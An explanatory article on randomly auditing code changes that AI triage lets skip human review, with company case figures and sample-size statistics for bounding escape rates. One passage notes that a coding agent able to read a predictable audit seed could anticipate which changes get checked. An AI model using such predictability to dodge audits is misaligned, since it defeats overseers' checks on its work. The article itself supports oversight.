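# Random audits of code changes that automated triage exempted from human review

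## What is a random audit of code changes that skipped human review?

In code review, a second engineer reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. The author opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description and a line-by-line record (the "diff") of what it adds and removes. A colleague then approves it or asks for corrections. A growing number of software teams let an automated system decide that some changes can skip this review. A random audit checks those decisions. People carefully examine a random sample of the unreviewed changes and use what they find to estimate how many of all the unreviewed changes contain defects that review should have stopped.

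### From opening to merge

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes such a system at Vercel, a web-hosting company, in a repository that receives over 400 pull requests a week. Suppose a developer there opens a pull request that tidies up a function for displaying dates. Vercel's system sends the diff, title and description to a language model, which returns a label, HIGH or LOW, and the lines of code that support it. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as HIGH. Styling, tests, documentation, refactors (rewrites meant to leave behaviour unchanged) and switched-off features count as LOW. Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that touches 100 or more files is always HIGH, and changes to certain protected parts of the code always need human review.

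The date change is a refactor, so triage rates it LOW. An automated agent then posts an approval, which satisfies the repository setting that blocks a merge until someone approves. Previously, a human reviewer could have refused the change at this point, but now it merges without human review.

*Triage* is the automated labelling step. A *skipped change* is one that triage marks low-risk and that merges, or would merge, with no human review. Some companies still have a person merge these changes. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, reports that at Ona, which sells tools for coding agents, the automated reviewer approves and a human always merges. A change merged this way still counts as skipped, because a person can merge it without reading the code. A low-risk change does not count as skipped if a colleague chooses to review it anyway.

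### Why teams let changes skip review

Code changes skip human review mainly because there are so many of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. In IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, which reported these figures, the security researcher Darren Meyer blames pressure from markets, managers and investors to ship faster. The study also gives a more mechanical explanation: the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The remaining human review also became less detailed,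 with the share of pull requests that had at least one written comment from a human reviewer falling from about 39% to about 21%.

The fall from 89% to 68% is not a figure for the industry, because it comes from one company that is an unusually keen adopter of AI tools. Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that review of human-written pull requests held steady in those projects, while review of agent-written ones was lower but improving. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked at leading open-source AI projects and found more code with less human review commentary per line. The review backlog behind that fall is a common complaint, though. At the software company Assembled, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after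 engineers adopted coding agents (Wang, 2026, *Code review bottlenecks*).

Teams seem to skip review more often when they see less risk. In open-source projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agent-written pull requests for tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% for refactors and 25% for bug fixes. Triage turns that habit into a rule. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and to monitor the code that humans no longer review. A random audit is one way to monitor it.

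### Escapes and misrouting

Suppose the tidied-up function now converts a plain calendar date into the viewer's local time, so customers in the Americas see their subscription renewing a day early. The tests pass because they run on a server set to Greenwich time. This change is an *escape*, which is a skipped change with a defect that a competent reviewer with enough time should have caught.

The definition sets a higher standard than everyday review. Phamous and colleagues found that before Vercel introduced triage, humans approved over half of the repository's pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. A reviewer working that quickly might well have missed the date bug, but the bug would still count as an escape. The definition excludes defects that no reader of the change could have foreseen, such as the function breaking because an outside supplier changes its date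 format a month later.

The *escape rate* is the share of skipped changes that are escapes. If 500 changes skip review and 4 are escapes, the escape rate is 0.8%, whether or not anyone finds those 4.

*Misrouting* means marking a change low-risk when the written policy required human review, whether or not the change has a defect. Ona's policy, for instance, requires human review of any change that adds or alters a database migration (a script that changes how a database is organised). Suppose a twelve-line pull request called "speed up search" also contains a migration. If triage marks it low-risk, it is misrouted, even if the migration is flawless. The date function was correctly routed, because the policy allowed a refactor to skip review, but a defect still got through. An auditor should record both whether each change was misrouted and whether it has a defect, because misrouting points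 to a fault in the classifier, while escapes among correctly routed changes mean that the policy is too generous.

Automated triage sometimes misroutes changes. Phamous and colleagues report that Vercel's classifier flags 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as HIGH. The remaining 7% and 8% would skip a review that the written categories require, unless a fixed rule caught them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) treats such errors as the critical drawback of routing by risk and proposes an extra stage to review the routing decisions.

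### Why the choice has to be random

Companies already look at some of the changes that skipped human review. Vercel's engineers can click a link marked "Incorrect?" when they disagree with a label. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes a system at Rewind, which backs up other companies' data. Whenever an incident report mentions a pull request, the system checks whether the AI reviewer had approved it. Both methods are good ways to find defects, but neither can give an escape rate.

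Suppose 3,000 changes skipped review and 60 of them drew complaints. Engineers examine those 60 and find 12 escapes. Dividing 12 by 60 gives 20%, which is surely too high for all 3,000, because changes that draw complaints are more likely to contain escapes. Dividing 12 by 3,000 gives 0.4%, but that assumes the other 2,940 contain no escapes, and nobody has checked them. The true rate could be 0.4% or 4% and the complaints would look the same, because customers may never report some defects, such as a renewal date that is one day off.

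Voluntary reviews have a similar weakness. North reports that when a human also reviewed a pull request the bot had approved, the human agreed about 99% of the time. That is encouraging, but North doesn't describe selecting these pull requests at random, and the agreement rate alone can't show whether they were better or worse than the rest. They could be worse if engineers asked for reviews of changes that worried them, or better if colleagues mostly picked easy changes to approve.

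A lottery avoids this. If every skipped change has the same one-in-ten chance of selection, the lottery picks escapes just as often as it picks clean changes, and on average the share of escapes in the sample equals the share among all skipped changes. That holds even for kinds of defect that nobody has thought of, because the draw doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions. Teams should still examine suspicious changes, but they should keep those results out of the estimate. (If the lottery happens to pick a change that someone has complained about, it counts like any other.)

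The alternative to sampling is to examine every exempted change. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a company where a human looks back each week at every merge the AI reviewer approved. This leaves no doubt about which changes were looked at, but people must again do most of the reading that triage was meant to save.

### Drawing the sample

The draw starts from a complete list of skipped changes. Rewind labels every pull request that its bot approves, so a single query returns all of them for a quarter. A complete list is harder to get when changes reach the shared code by several routes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes one route for code edits by fixed scripts, which skip the AI reviewer once engineers have vetted the script, and other routes for AI-generated and human-written changes, which go through the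 AI reviewer. A list taken from the AI reviewer's log would miss every scripted edit. It is safer to start from the full merge history and remove whatever a human reviewed. That comparison also finds any change that merged with neither triage nor review, which is a separate and probably more urgent problem.

Random selection happens after the triage decision. If it happened first, triage or the author could treat the selected changes differently, and the sample would no longer resemble the other exempted changes. The auditor also needs the exact version that triage labelled. A selected change has to stay selected. If an author could escape the audit by pushing a trivial edit, or an auditor could swap a tedious 900-line refactor for something shorter, that would bring back the bias that random selection removed.

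Neither the author nor the reviewing model should be able to predict which changes will be audited. Choosing every tenth pull request is predictable, and so is using a random-number generator whose starting value sits in the repository, where a coding agent can read it. The simplest method is to have someone outside the team draw from the list of exempted changes after it has closed. Predictability matters even when no one is cheating, because people take more care over work they know someone will check. A model shouldn't choose what to audit either. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Asking a model to pick the doubtful cases as well would leave the problems it can't detect unexamined, because it wouldn't flag those changes as doubtful.

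### Auditing before or after the merge

A team can hold each selected change until an auditor has read it, or let it merge and audit it later.

Holding a selected change until it is audited prevents harm, because the auditor can stop the date bug before any customer sees it. With a one-in-ten lottery, it prevents at most about a tenth of the harm, since the other nine-tenths of escapes merge as before. Holding also delays the change. At Vercel the median skipped change merged in 0.5 hours and the median reviewed one in 2.3, and at the 90th percentile the gap was 58 hours. Reviewed changes were probably harder on average, so not all of that gap is due to waiting, but a selected change would still lose much of the speed that triage gave it. Holding also lets the author see which changes are in the sample. If the author finds and fixes the defect before the auditor does, the change must still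 count as an escape, because without the lottery it would have merged with the defect. An auditor may also hurry when an impatient author is waiting, as reviewers do.

Auditing after the merge delays nobody and lets the auditor take as much time as the definition of an escape assumes. However, any defect is live in the meantime, for a week or more if the team draws its sample weekly, so auditing after the merge suits changes that are easy to undo. If an error would destroy or expose data, holding the change until the audit is finished is worth the delay.

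Meta uses both timings, though not for a random sample. Adams and colleagues report that approved changes from automated sources merge after a delay during which a human can reject them. Some human-written changes merge at once, and a human reviews them afterward, but Meta waives this review for those that pass stricter checks.

### The upper bound, and an invented team

A sample with no escapes can rule out a high escape rate, but it does not prove that there are no escapes among the unexamined changes. The *upper bound* is the highest escape rate compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, here 95%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a sample would contain so few escapes less than 5% of the time. For the same share of escapes found, a larger sample lowers the upper bound.

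A hypothetical team audits changes after the merge. At the end of each week, it draws 23 changes from that week's list of 230. These figures are invented, though the team's size is close to that of the Vercel repository.

| | Per week | Per 13-week quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 400 | 5,200 |
| Skipped changes | 230 | 2,990 |
| Audits | 23 | 299 |

The team has also set a *tolerable rate* of 1%, another invented number. If the escape rate is higher than that, the team will tighten triage and send more changes back to human reviewers. At exactly 1%, a quarter's 2,990 skipped changes would contain about 30 escapes, and the audit would examine three of them on average.

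If a week of 23 audits finds no escapes, the true escape rate could still be 12%. If a quarter of 299 audits finds none, the upper bound falls to just under 1%, provided that the auditors recognise every escape they examine.

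## What do teams that skip review measure now?

Teams that let changes skip review mostly publish how much faster they merge. When they report on quality, they usually count reverts and production incidents. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, and a production incident is a failure in the live service serious enough for the company to log. Both may rise when escapes do, but neither is the same as an escape. Nearly all the published figures come from companies describing their own systems, and some of those companies sell the tools they describe.

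Some accounts cover only speed. Stark reports that Ona's median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and that merged pull requests roughly tripled between two four-week periods, but gives no figure for reverts, incidents or defects.

### No reverts against two

Vercel's trial offers the most direct comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes. Triage marked 1,184 changes low-risk. Engineers later reverted none of the 671 that skipped review and two of the 513 that had a human review anyway. Phamous and colleagues correctly conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference, but two reverts are too few to measure one.

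| | Skipped review | Reviewed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk changes | 671 | 513 |
| Reverts | 0 | 2 |
| Revert rate | 0% | 0.39% |
| 95% interval (Wilson method) | 0% to 0.57% | 0.11% to 1.41% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound (exact method) | 0.45% | 1.22% |

The intervals are calculated from Vercel's counts using the Wilson method. Vercel used the same method and published an upper limit of 0.6% for skipped changes. Most of the skipped group's interval overlaps the other one.

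Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this lopsided if skipping review makes no difference. In that case, the two reverts are equally likely to fall on any of the 1,184 changes. The first falls on a reviewed change with probability 513/1,184, and if it does, the second does too with probability 512/1,183, so chance alone would produce Vercel's result about 19% of the time. The result would not be very surprising even if skipping review were harmful. If a skipped change were twice as likely as a reviewed one to be reverted, both reverts would still fall on reviewed changes about 8% of the time.

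The trial also didn't assign changes to the two groups at random. Any author could request a review that triage no longer required, and 43% of the low-risk changes got one. Phamous and colleagues attribute this to teams that like review for collaboration and sharing knowledge. Some authors may also have asked because a change worried them, which would make skipping review look safer than it is. Seventy percent of the reviews contained no comments, so the trial mostly compares no review with a silent approval. Those two could have the same revert rate even if a careful review would have found many problems.

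The follow-up was probably short as well. At more than 400 pull requests a week, with 58% skipping review, 671 skipped changes amount to about three weeks of merging. The post gives no minimum time between a merge and the final count, so problems in some changes may have had only days to appear.

Vercel also tracked rollbacks, in which engineers return the live service to an earlier version. These fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week. The team traced each rollback to the change that triggered it, and none of those changes had been approved automatically. The only rollback tied to an incident came from a redirect change that triage had marked HIGH and a human had approved. Human reviewers let defects through too, although a single case can't show how often.

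The trial does support the claim that triage sorts changes usefully. The revert rate for all changes in the repository was 1.7% before the trial, while the rate for low-risk changes was about 0.2%, whether or not they were reviewed. Vercel set its threshold for stopping the trial at three times the 1.7% rate.

### Half a million changes, picked for low risk

Meta measures reverts and production incidents. Its system, RADAR, had reviewed 535,290 changes when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. Those changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. With samples this large, chance is not a plausible explanation for either gap.

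Selection is a very plausible explanation. Most changes must get a low rating from the Diff Risk Score, a model Meta built mainly to predict production incidents, before RADAR will accept them. Adams and colleagues illustrate the model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of unflagged ones, even if people reviewed both groups in the same way. RADAR's limits are much tighter. By default, a human-written change has to be among the safest 5%. Some automated sources also need an incident-free record before RADAR admits them, so a low incident rate is partly an entry requirement for them.

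The paper lists the lack of random assignment as a threat to its findings, along with eligibility rules that changed during the rollout. It also describes reverts and incidents as proxies that don't capture every kind of harm: engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, some reverts are only precautions, and it can be hard to tell which of several changes merged close together caused an incident.

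Both rates may also be too low for the changes that RADAR merged itself, because Adams and colleagues calculate them over all the changes it reviewed. RADAR merged only 331,720 of those. People may have merged many of the remaining 203,570 after a normal review, and their authors may have abandoned others, which nobody could then revert. In the worst case, every revert and incident came from the changes that RADAR merged. Their revert rate would still be only a little over half the rate for other changes, rather than a third, and their incident rate would be about one thirty-first. The paper gives only ratios, so a reader can't work out how many reverts or incidents there were.

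The paper also claims that Meta relaxed the risk limit for some changes, from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, without reducing safety. The evidence is the same pair of ratios, calculated over all 535,290 changes. Because the ratios combine changes from before and after the relaxation, they could hide a rise in reverts among the newly admitted changes.

A footnote comes closer to a count of escapes. Domain experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote's wording is slightly unclear. Whether a reviewer would have caught the problem is the right question to ask experts, and their answer favours Meta. But they considered only changes that had already caused an incident, so their judgement doesn't cover defects that did less damage or that nobody had found.

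### Who wrote the code and who approved it

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company, which makes customer-service software, reverted 0.53% of AI-authored changes to its backend code (the part that runs on servers) and 5.39% of human-authored ones. For code that runs in the customer's browser, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. North cites the backend rates when explaining why Rewind let an AI reviewer approve changes. Those rates compare changes by who wrote them, not who approved them, so they don't show that AI approval is ten times safer than human approval.

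However, the comparison is between AI-written and human-written code, regardless of who approved it. A human probably approved most of the AI-authored changes. Intercom says that over 93% of its pull requests are agent-driven and just over 19% are automatically approved. Even if every automatically approved change was agent-driven, about 74% of all pull requests were agent-driven and had a human approver, which is roughly four-fifths of the agent-driven total. So the 0.53% mostly describes changes that did not skip review, assuming that "agent-driven" means much the same as "AI-authored" and that the shares were similar when the company counted its reverts.

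The figures are hard to interpret even as a comparison of human and AI authors. If people now write only a small part of the code by hand, that part may be the hardest or most urgent work. He and colleagues had a similar label for AI-authored pull requests in their data. They treat comparisons based on it only as correlations, because the labeled changes may differ from the rest in other ways.

Intercom reports one outcome for changes that an AI approved. In a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, engineers reverted none, which puts the upper bound on the revert rate at about 3%. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, Intercom released another 497 changes without human review. That is enough to estimate the revert rate more precisely, but the company hasn't published how many it later reverted.

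### Months without an incident

Customer.io, which sells customer messaging software, reports a longer record without incidents. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, by Bates, reports more than 500 AI-approved pull requests over three months and no production incidents. With no incidents in 500 changes, the upper bound on the share of changes that cause one is 0.6%.

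Whether 0.6% is low depends on how often reviewed changes of the same kind cause incidents, which Bates does not report. If one in 2,000 did, 500 approvals would still pass without an incident about 60% of the time even if skipping review doubled the risk. Incidents are so rare per change that a few hundred changes can only rule out a very large increase in risk.

At Rewind, too, North reports no reverts or incidents among approved changes, but the figures cover only two weeks. In the first week, the bot's verdicts had no effect, so no changes skipped review. At about forty pull requests a day and an approval rate of 40%, the bot gave perhaps 200 approvals over the two weeks. Many were for routine version updates to internal libraries, which had already passed tests elsewhere. North describes the numbers as directional and expects the approval rate to fall as the bot takes on more original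 code.

Wang is similarly cautious about Assembled, where the automated reviewer approved 43% of merges in the three weeks after its full launch. Reverts held steady at 0.8% of pull requests and weekly bug reports fell by 27%, but Wang calls the period too short to be conclusive because bug reports arrive late. Both figures also cover all changes, whoever approved them. Wang thinks human reviewers gave large changes more attention once the small ones had left their queue. If so, fewer defects in reviewed changes could offset more defects in skipped ones and keep the overall revert rate flat.

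### Agreement with human reviewers

Agreement rates don't depend on anything going wrong in production, so teams get results from them sooner. Rewind required 90% agreement between its bot and human reviewers before letting the bot approve changes alone, and the 99% that North reports is well above that. The evidence from the trial week is better than it first looks, because human review carried on as before, so people should have reviewed nearly everything the bot approved and not just the changes they were curious about.

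Agreement with human reviewers is a weak test because they approve nearly all low-risk changes. At Vercel, reviewers formally requested corrections on 0.9% of low-risk changes. If that is a share of all 1,184, it is about 2% of the ones that anyone reviewed. A bot that approved all of those changes without reading them would therefore have agreed with the human reviewers 98% or 99% of the time. Judging whether Rewind's bot does better than that would require knowing how often it objected to the changes that people objected to.

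The remaining 1% deserves more attention than the 99%, but North doesn't describe what those reviewers objected to. If each objection concerned a real defect, the escape rate would be at least 1%, the tolerable rate that the invented team chose. If the objections were matters of taste, the rate could be far lower. The agreement figure could also be too high, because human reviewers can see the bot's verdict on the pull request before deciding.

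Reviewers object to more changes than engineers later revert. At Vercel, reviewers requested corrections on 0.9% of low-risk changes, while engineers reverted 0.2%. If the 671 skipped changes resembled the reviewed ones, reviewers would have formally objected to between 6 and 14 of them, yet engineers reverted none. Many such objections concern style or design, so this range isn't an estimate of escapes, but it does make the absence of reverts less reassuring.

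### What reverts and incidents leave out

For the revert rate to reflect the bug in the date function that shows some customers their renewal a day early, a customer has to notice and complain, support staff have to pass the complaint on, and an engineer has to trace it to a tidy-up from weeks before. The team then has to undo the tidy-up, but many developers would write a one-line fix instead, which wouldn't change the revert rate. The number of incidents wouldn't change either, because nothing crashed.

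Fixes of this kind greatly outnumber reverts. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) searched the histories of 22 large open-source projects in C and C++ and found that about 430,000 of 3.37 million changes related to fixes, or 13%, were reverts. These projects may not resemble a company's web application, where undoing a change can take one click. Still, a team that counts only reverts probably misses most of the defects it later repairs.

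Revert rates can also overstate defects, because developers revert some changes for other reasons. Nam and colleagues wanted to use reverts as reliable markers of defective code, so they used a language model to classify the evidence for 6,257 reverted changes, three times each, and kept a change only if all three runs attributed the revert to a defect. They discarded about half, mostly because the developers hadn't explained the revert clearly enough. Some of the discarded changes were surely defective, but others were reverted because of a policy change or a formatting dispute. A team that relies on its revert rate should at least record the reason for each revert.

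Reverts can also come long after the merge. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) followed patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When developers wrote a patch in response to a bug-finding tool's warning and it turned out to be a mistake, the median time to the revert was 250 days. For patches generated from a template, it was 20 days. Linux development moves more slowly than a web company's, so these figures don't transfer directly. But a count taken three weeks after the merge would have missed more than half of the reverts in the slower group.

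Suppose that 3% of the invented team's skipped changes are escapes, three times what it has decided to tolerate. That is about 90 escapes in a quarter. Suppose also that people notice half of them by the end of the quarter, and that developers revert one in eight of those and patch the rest. After these losses, the team would record about six reverts, a revert rate of 0.2%. That is half the rate Vercel saw among low-risk changes that people did review, so a manager with only this figure would probably conclude that triage was working well.

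Some serious defects may never produce an incident. Bates describes a change in which a developer meant to send an outside service a user's ID and recent activity, but the object being sent also contained the whole user record, including names and email addresses. The service stored whatever it received. The code was tidy and the tests passed. Customer.io's AI reviewer detected the leak and sent the change to a human. If it had approved the change, personal data would have kept leaving the company without causing a crash or affecting any reliability chart.

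Revert rates are also harder to interpret when the number of changes grows. He and colleagues found that revert rates and later fixes stayed flat as automated review spread and human review declined, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the company was merging far more code by then. If the number of changes triples and the revert rate holds steady, the number of reverts, which is what customers experience, triples too.

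Reverts and incidents still work well as an alarm. They take almost no effort to count, they cover every change and not just a sample, and a sharp rise in either is bad news whatever its cause. But teams can't use them to put an upper bound on the escape rate, because nobody knows what fraction of escapes ends in a revert or an incident. Skipping review may itself lower that fraction, because when no colleague has read a change, fewer people can connect it with a problem that appears a month later.

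### People who read the changes afterwards

A few companies have people look at changes that an AI approved. Mirage Security looks back each week at every AI-approved merge, mainly to catch misrouting, and a quick look may be enough for that. The list of files in a pull request will usually show that "speed up search" also contains a database migration. Finding the date bug takes longer because the reader has to think through what the function does for a customer in another time zone. The invented team has 230 skipped changes a week. Looking at all of them would take about 19 hours at five minutes each, or 115 hours at half an hour each. Its 23 audits take 11.5 hours at half an hour each.

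Reviewers who check Meta's changes after the merge could record how often they find something that should have stopped it. This would give a kind of escape rate for the changes they read, but it would not cover the changes for which Meta waives this later review. Adams and colleagues don't publish such a figure, and they name defect escape rates as future work.

At Assembled, the team that owned the approval policy began by reviewing every pull request itself and comparing its decisions with the system's. It then moved to daily reviews of approval quality, and later to less frequent ones. Wang reports one finding from the early stage, that the policy was far too conservative and sent people many changes that didn't need human review. There is no figure for how often it approved changes that people should have reviewed. Rewind's formal quarterly review also includes a sample, but of the bot's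 comments, which staff read for signs that its behaviour is drifting. That sample leaves out defects the bot missed, because it wouldn't have commented on them.

Searches up to October 2026 found no team that had published the results of a random audit of its skipped changes. The closest practice is at the AI company Anthropic. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* explains that humans review a sample of automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. A weighted sample can still give a sound estimate if the draw is random and the team records each change's chance of selection, because the team can then correct for the changes it examined more often. However, the article gives neither the number of changes that people read nor the number of defects they found. It does report a test on known defects, in which Anthropic's current automated checks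 would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those bugs had already got past the checks in use at the time, so they were probably harder to catch than average.

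## How many changes must be audited to bound the escape rate?

The required sample size depends on how low an upper bound the team wants and how many escapes it is willing to find in the sample. The number of changes that skipped review matters much less than most people expect. Suppose for now that auditors recognise every escape they examine. Real auditors miss some, so they need larger samples.

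All the audited changes have to come from those that skipped review. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study filters that decide which items people will look at, as triage does. They prove that checking the items a filter passes on to people, however many, can't put a useful limit on how much the filter wrongly left out. Vercel's reviewers could therefore read every HIGH change and still have no useful limit on the escape rate among the LOW ones.

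### No escapes in the sample

If the escape rate is p, a randomly chosen skipped change is clean with probability 1 − p, and a sample of n changes is entirely clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This assumes the draws are independent, which is nearly true when the sample is a small part of all skipped changes. At an escape rate of 1%, a sample of 100 changes would be clean 37% of the time, so a clean sample of 100 is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. A sample of 299 would be clean just under 5% of the time.

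To find the sample size for any bound, set that probability to 5% and solve for n:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A bound of 1% requires 299 audits (298.1 rounded up), which is the number the invented team carries out in a quarter. A bound of 5% requires 59 audits (58.4 rounded up).

By the *rule of three*, if a sample of n changes contains no escapes, the upper bound on the escape rate is about 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, or about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Substituting both gives n ≈ 3/p, or p ≈ 3/n. For 299 audits, the rule gives 1.003%, and the exact bound is 0.997%. The rule is slightly less accurate for small samples. For one week's 23 audits, it gives 13%, and the exact bound is 12.2%.

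Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and applies it to series of keyhole operations in which surgeons reported no catastrophic injuries to a blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital in a similar position to a team with automated triage. The hospital is short of beds with heart monitors, so it sends patients it considers low-risk to ordinary wards. After six months, none of the 100 patients sent there has come to harm, but by the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

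Some published sample sizes are larger because they are based on a two-sided interval. Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives about 350 clean cases for a 1% limit, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. Bland's table rounds the limits, and the exact requirement is 368. A one-sided bound suits an audit better, since a team would tighten triage only if the escape rate were too high.

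An upper bound on the escape rate describes the worst case, so it makes a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a cautious bound can cause problems when someone uses it in a later calculation. If the invented team took 1% as its actual escape rate, it would budget for repairing 30 escapes a quarter, when the real number might be two or three.

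### When the audit finds an escape

Suppose the quarter's 299 audits find one escape. The best estimate of the escape rate is 1 in 299, or 0.33%, which is well below the tolerable rate of 1%. But the upper bound is 1.58%, so the audit no longer rules out an intolerable rate. With two escapes the bound is 2.1%, and with three it is 2.6%.

These bounds come from a method that Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, introduced. The upper bound is the escape rate at which a sample would contain as few escapes as this one, or fewer, exactly 5% of the time. For one escape, that means solving

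(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no escapes. The second is the chance of exactly one, which could be any of the n changes in the sample. For two escapes, the left-hand side has a third term, n(n − 1)/2 × p² × (1 − p)^(n−2), because any of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of changes could be the escapes.

Solving the same equations for n gives the sample size for each acceptance number, the largest number of escapes a sample may contain and still pass:

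| Upper bound wanted | Acceptance number 0 | Acceptance number 1 | Acceptance number 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Halving the bound roughly doubles the number of audits needed. At 299 audits a quarter, the invented team would need about two and a half years to reach a bound of 0.1%. Allowing for escapes also takes longer. At 23 audits a week, the 473 audits needed to allow for one escape take almost five months, and the 628 needed to allow for two take more than six.

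Some simpler approximations require fewer audits. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calculates how much larger a sample must be when a team uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which guarantees the stated confidence. The guarantee is worth having for rare events, because the usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, has zero width when a sample contains no escapes. A single clean audit would then give an upper bound of zero.

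The team has to choose the sample size and acceptance number before it sees any results. Suppose it plans 299 audits with no escapes allowed, finds one escape, and then extends the sample to 473 audits with one allowed. Both plans appear in the table, but switching between them gives a team with a 1% escape rate two chances to pass. It would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that figure.

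### Why a fixed percentage is the wrong rule

The bound depends on the number of changes audited, because the formula (1 − p)^n includes n but not the percentage sampled. A clean sample of 299 gives an upper bound of about 1% whether it comes from 3,000 skipped changes or 300,000. A rule such as "audit 10% of skipped changes" therefore gives large and small teams very different bounds.

The total number of changes matters when the sample is a large part of it. An auditor never draws the same change twice, so each clean change drawn leaves fewer that could be escapes. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (2021) defines for samples drawn without replacement. If N changes contain M escapes, the chance that a sample of n misses them all is the number of ways to choose n changes from the N − M clean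 ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all N.

Take a single week of the invented team, with 230 skipped changes. An escape rate above 1% means at least three escapes. The chance that n audits miss all three is

(230 − n)(229 − n)(228 − n) / (230 × 229 × 228)

If three of the week's 230 changes are escapes, a random audit of 144 changes has a 5.1% chance of missing all three, and an audit of 145 has a 4.9% chance. So the team would have to audit 145 changes to bound that week's rate at 1% with 95% confidence. The sample has to be this large because three escapes are easy to miss. Over a quarter, a rate above 1% means at least 30 escapes, and a sample is much more likely to include one of them.

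| | One week | 13-week quarter | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped changes | 230 | 2,990 | 11,960 |
| Clean audits needed for a 1% bound | 145 | 283 | 294 |
| As a share of skipped changes | 63% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Upper bound after a clean 10% sample | 11.3% | 0.94% | 0.23% |
| Escapes that could still be there | 26 | 28 | 28 |

For the quarter, 283 audits are enough, slightly fewer than the 299 that the simpler formula requires. The team's one-in-ten lottery gives a 1% bound only because about 3,000 changes skip review each quarter. If half as many skipped review, the same lottery would give a bound of nearly 2%. For all 331,720 changes that Meta's RADAR system had merged, 298 clean audits would be enough for a 1% bound.

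Auditing a fixed percentage does keep the number of escapes that could remain roughly constant. After a clean 10% sample, as many as 26 to 28 could remain, depending on the column of the table. If each escape could expose customers' data, a team might reasonably care more about that number than about the rate, and its sample would then have to grow with the number of skipped changes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this growth is unavoidable. Ruling out m missed items among N takes a number of checks roughly proportional to N/m, even if the auditor chooses each item based on earlier results. The invented team would need 773 clean audits to rule out ten or more escapes in a quarter, and 2,841, or 95% of the changes that skipped review, to rule out even one.

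*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) shows the same effect in AI-generated documents. In its experiments, a checker examines five claims from a document that contains two false or unsupported ones. The document passes about 22% of the time if it has 10 claims and about 88% of the time if it has 80. Similarly, if a team triples its merges and keeps auditing 299 changes a quarter, a clean sample still gives a bound of about 1%, but that bound now allows up to 90 escapes instead of 30.

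The quarterly figures combine 13 weekly samples. If the bound covers only that quarter's changes, combining the samples requires only that every change have the same chance of selection. Randomly drawing 23 of 230 changes each week achieves that. If 460 changes skipped review one week, 23 audits would give each of them half the usual chance, so the team should draw 46 that week or give those results double weight.

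Teams usually want to know about next quarter as well, which requires the stronger assumption that the escape rate stays roughly constant. Suppose it is 0.2% for 11 weeks, and then an update to the triage model raises it to 3% for the last two. The average over the quarter is about 0.6%, so a bound of 1% would be correct. But the current rate would be three times what the team tolerates, and the 46 audits from those two weeks could rule out only rates above about 6%. The escape rate could also change when the team adopts a new coding agent, rewrites its policy or starts a different kind of work. Any of these is a good reason to start a new pool.

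### How often a good quarter fails

The invented team's plan of 299 audits with no escapes allowed almost always fails a quarter with an escape rate of 1% or more, but it also fails many good quarters. If the true escape rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the tolerable rate, the chance of a clean sample is 0.998^299, or 55%. The team would fail its audit in the other 45% of such quarters and tighten triage unnecessarily.

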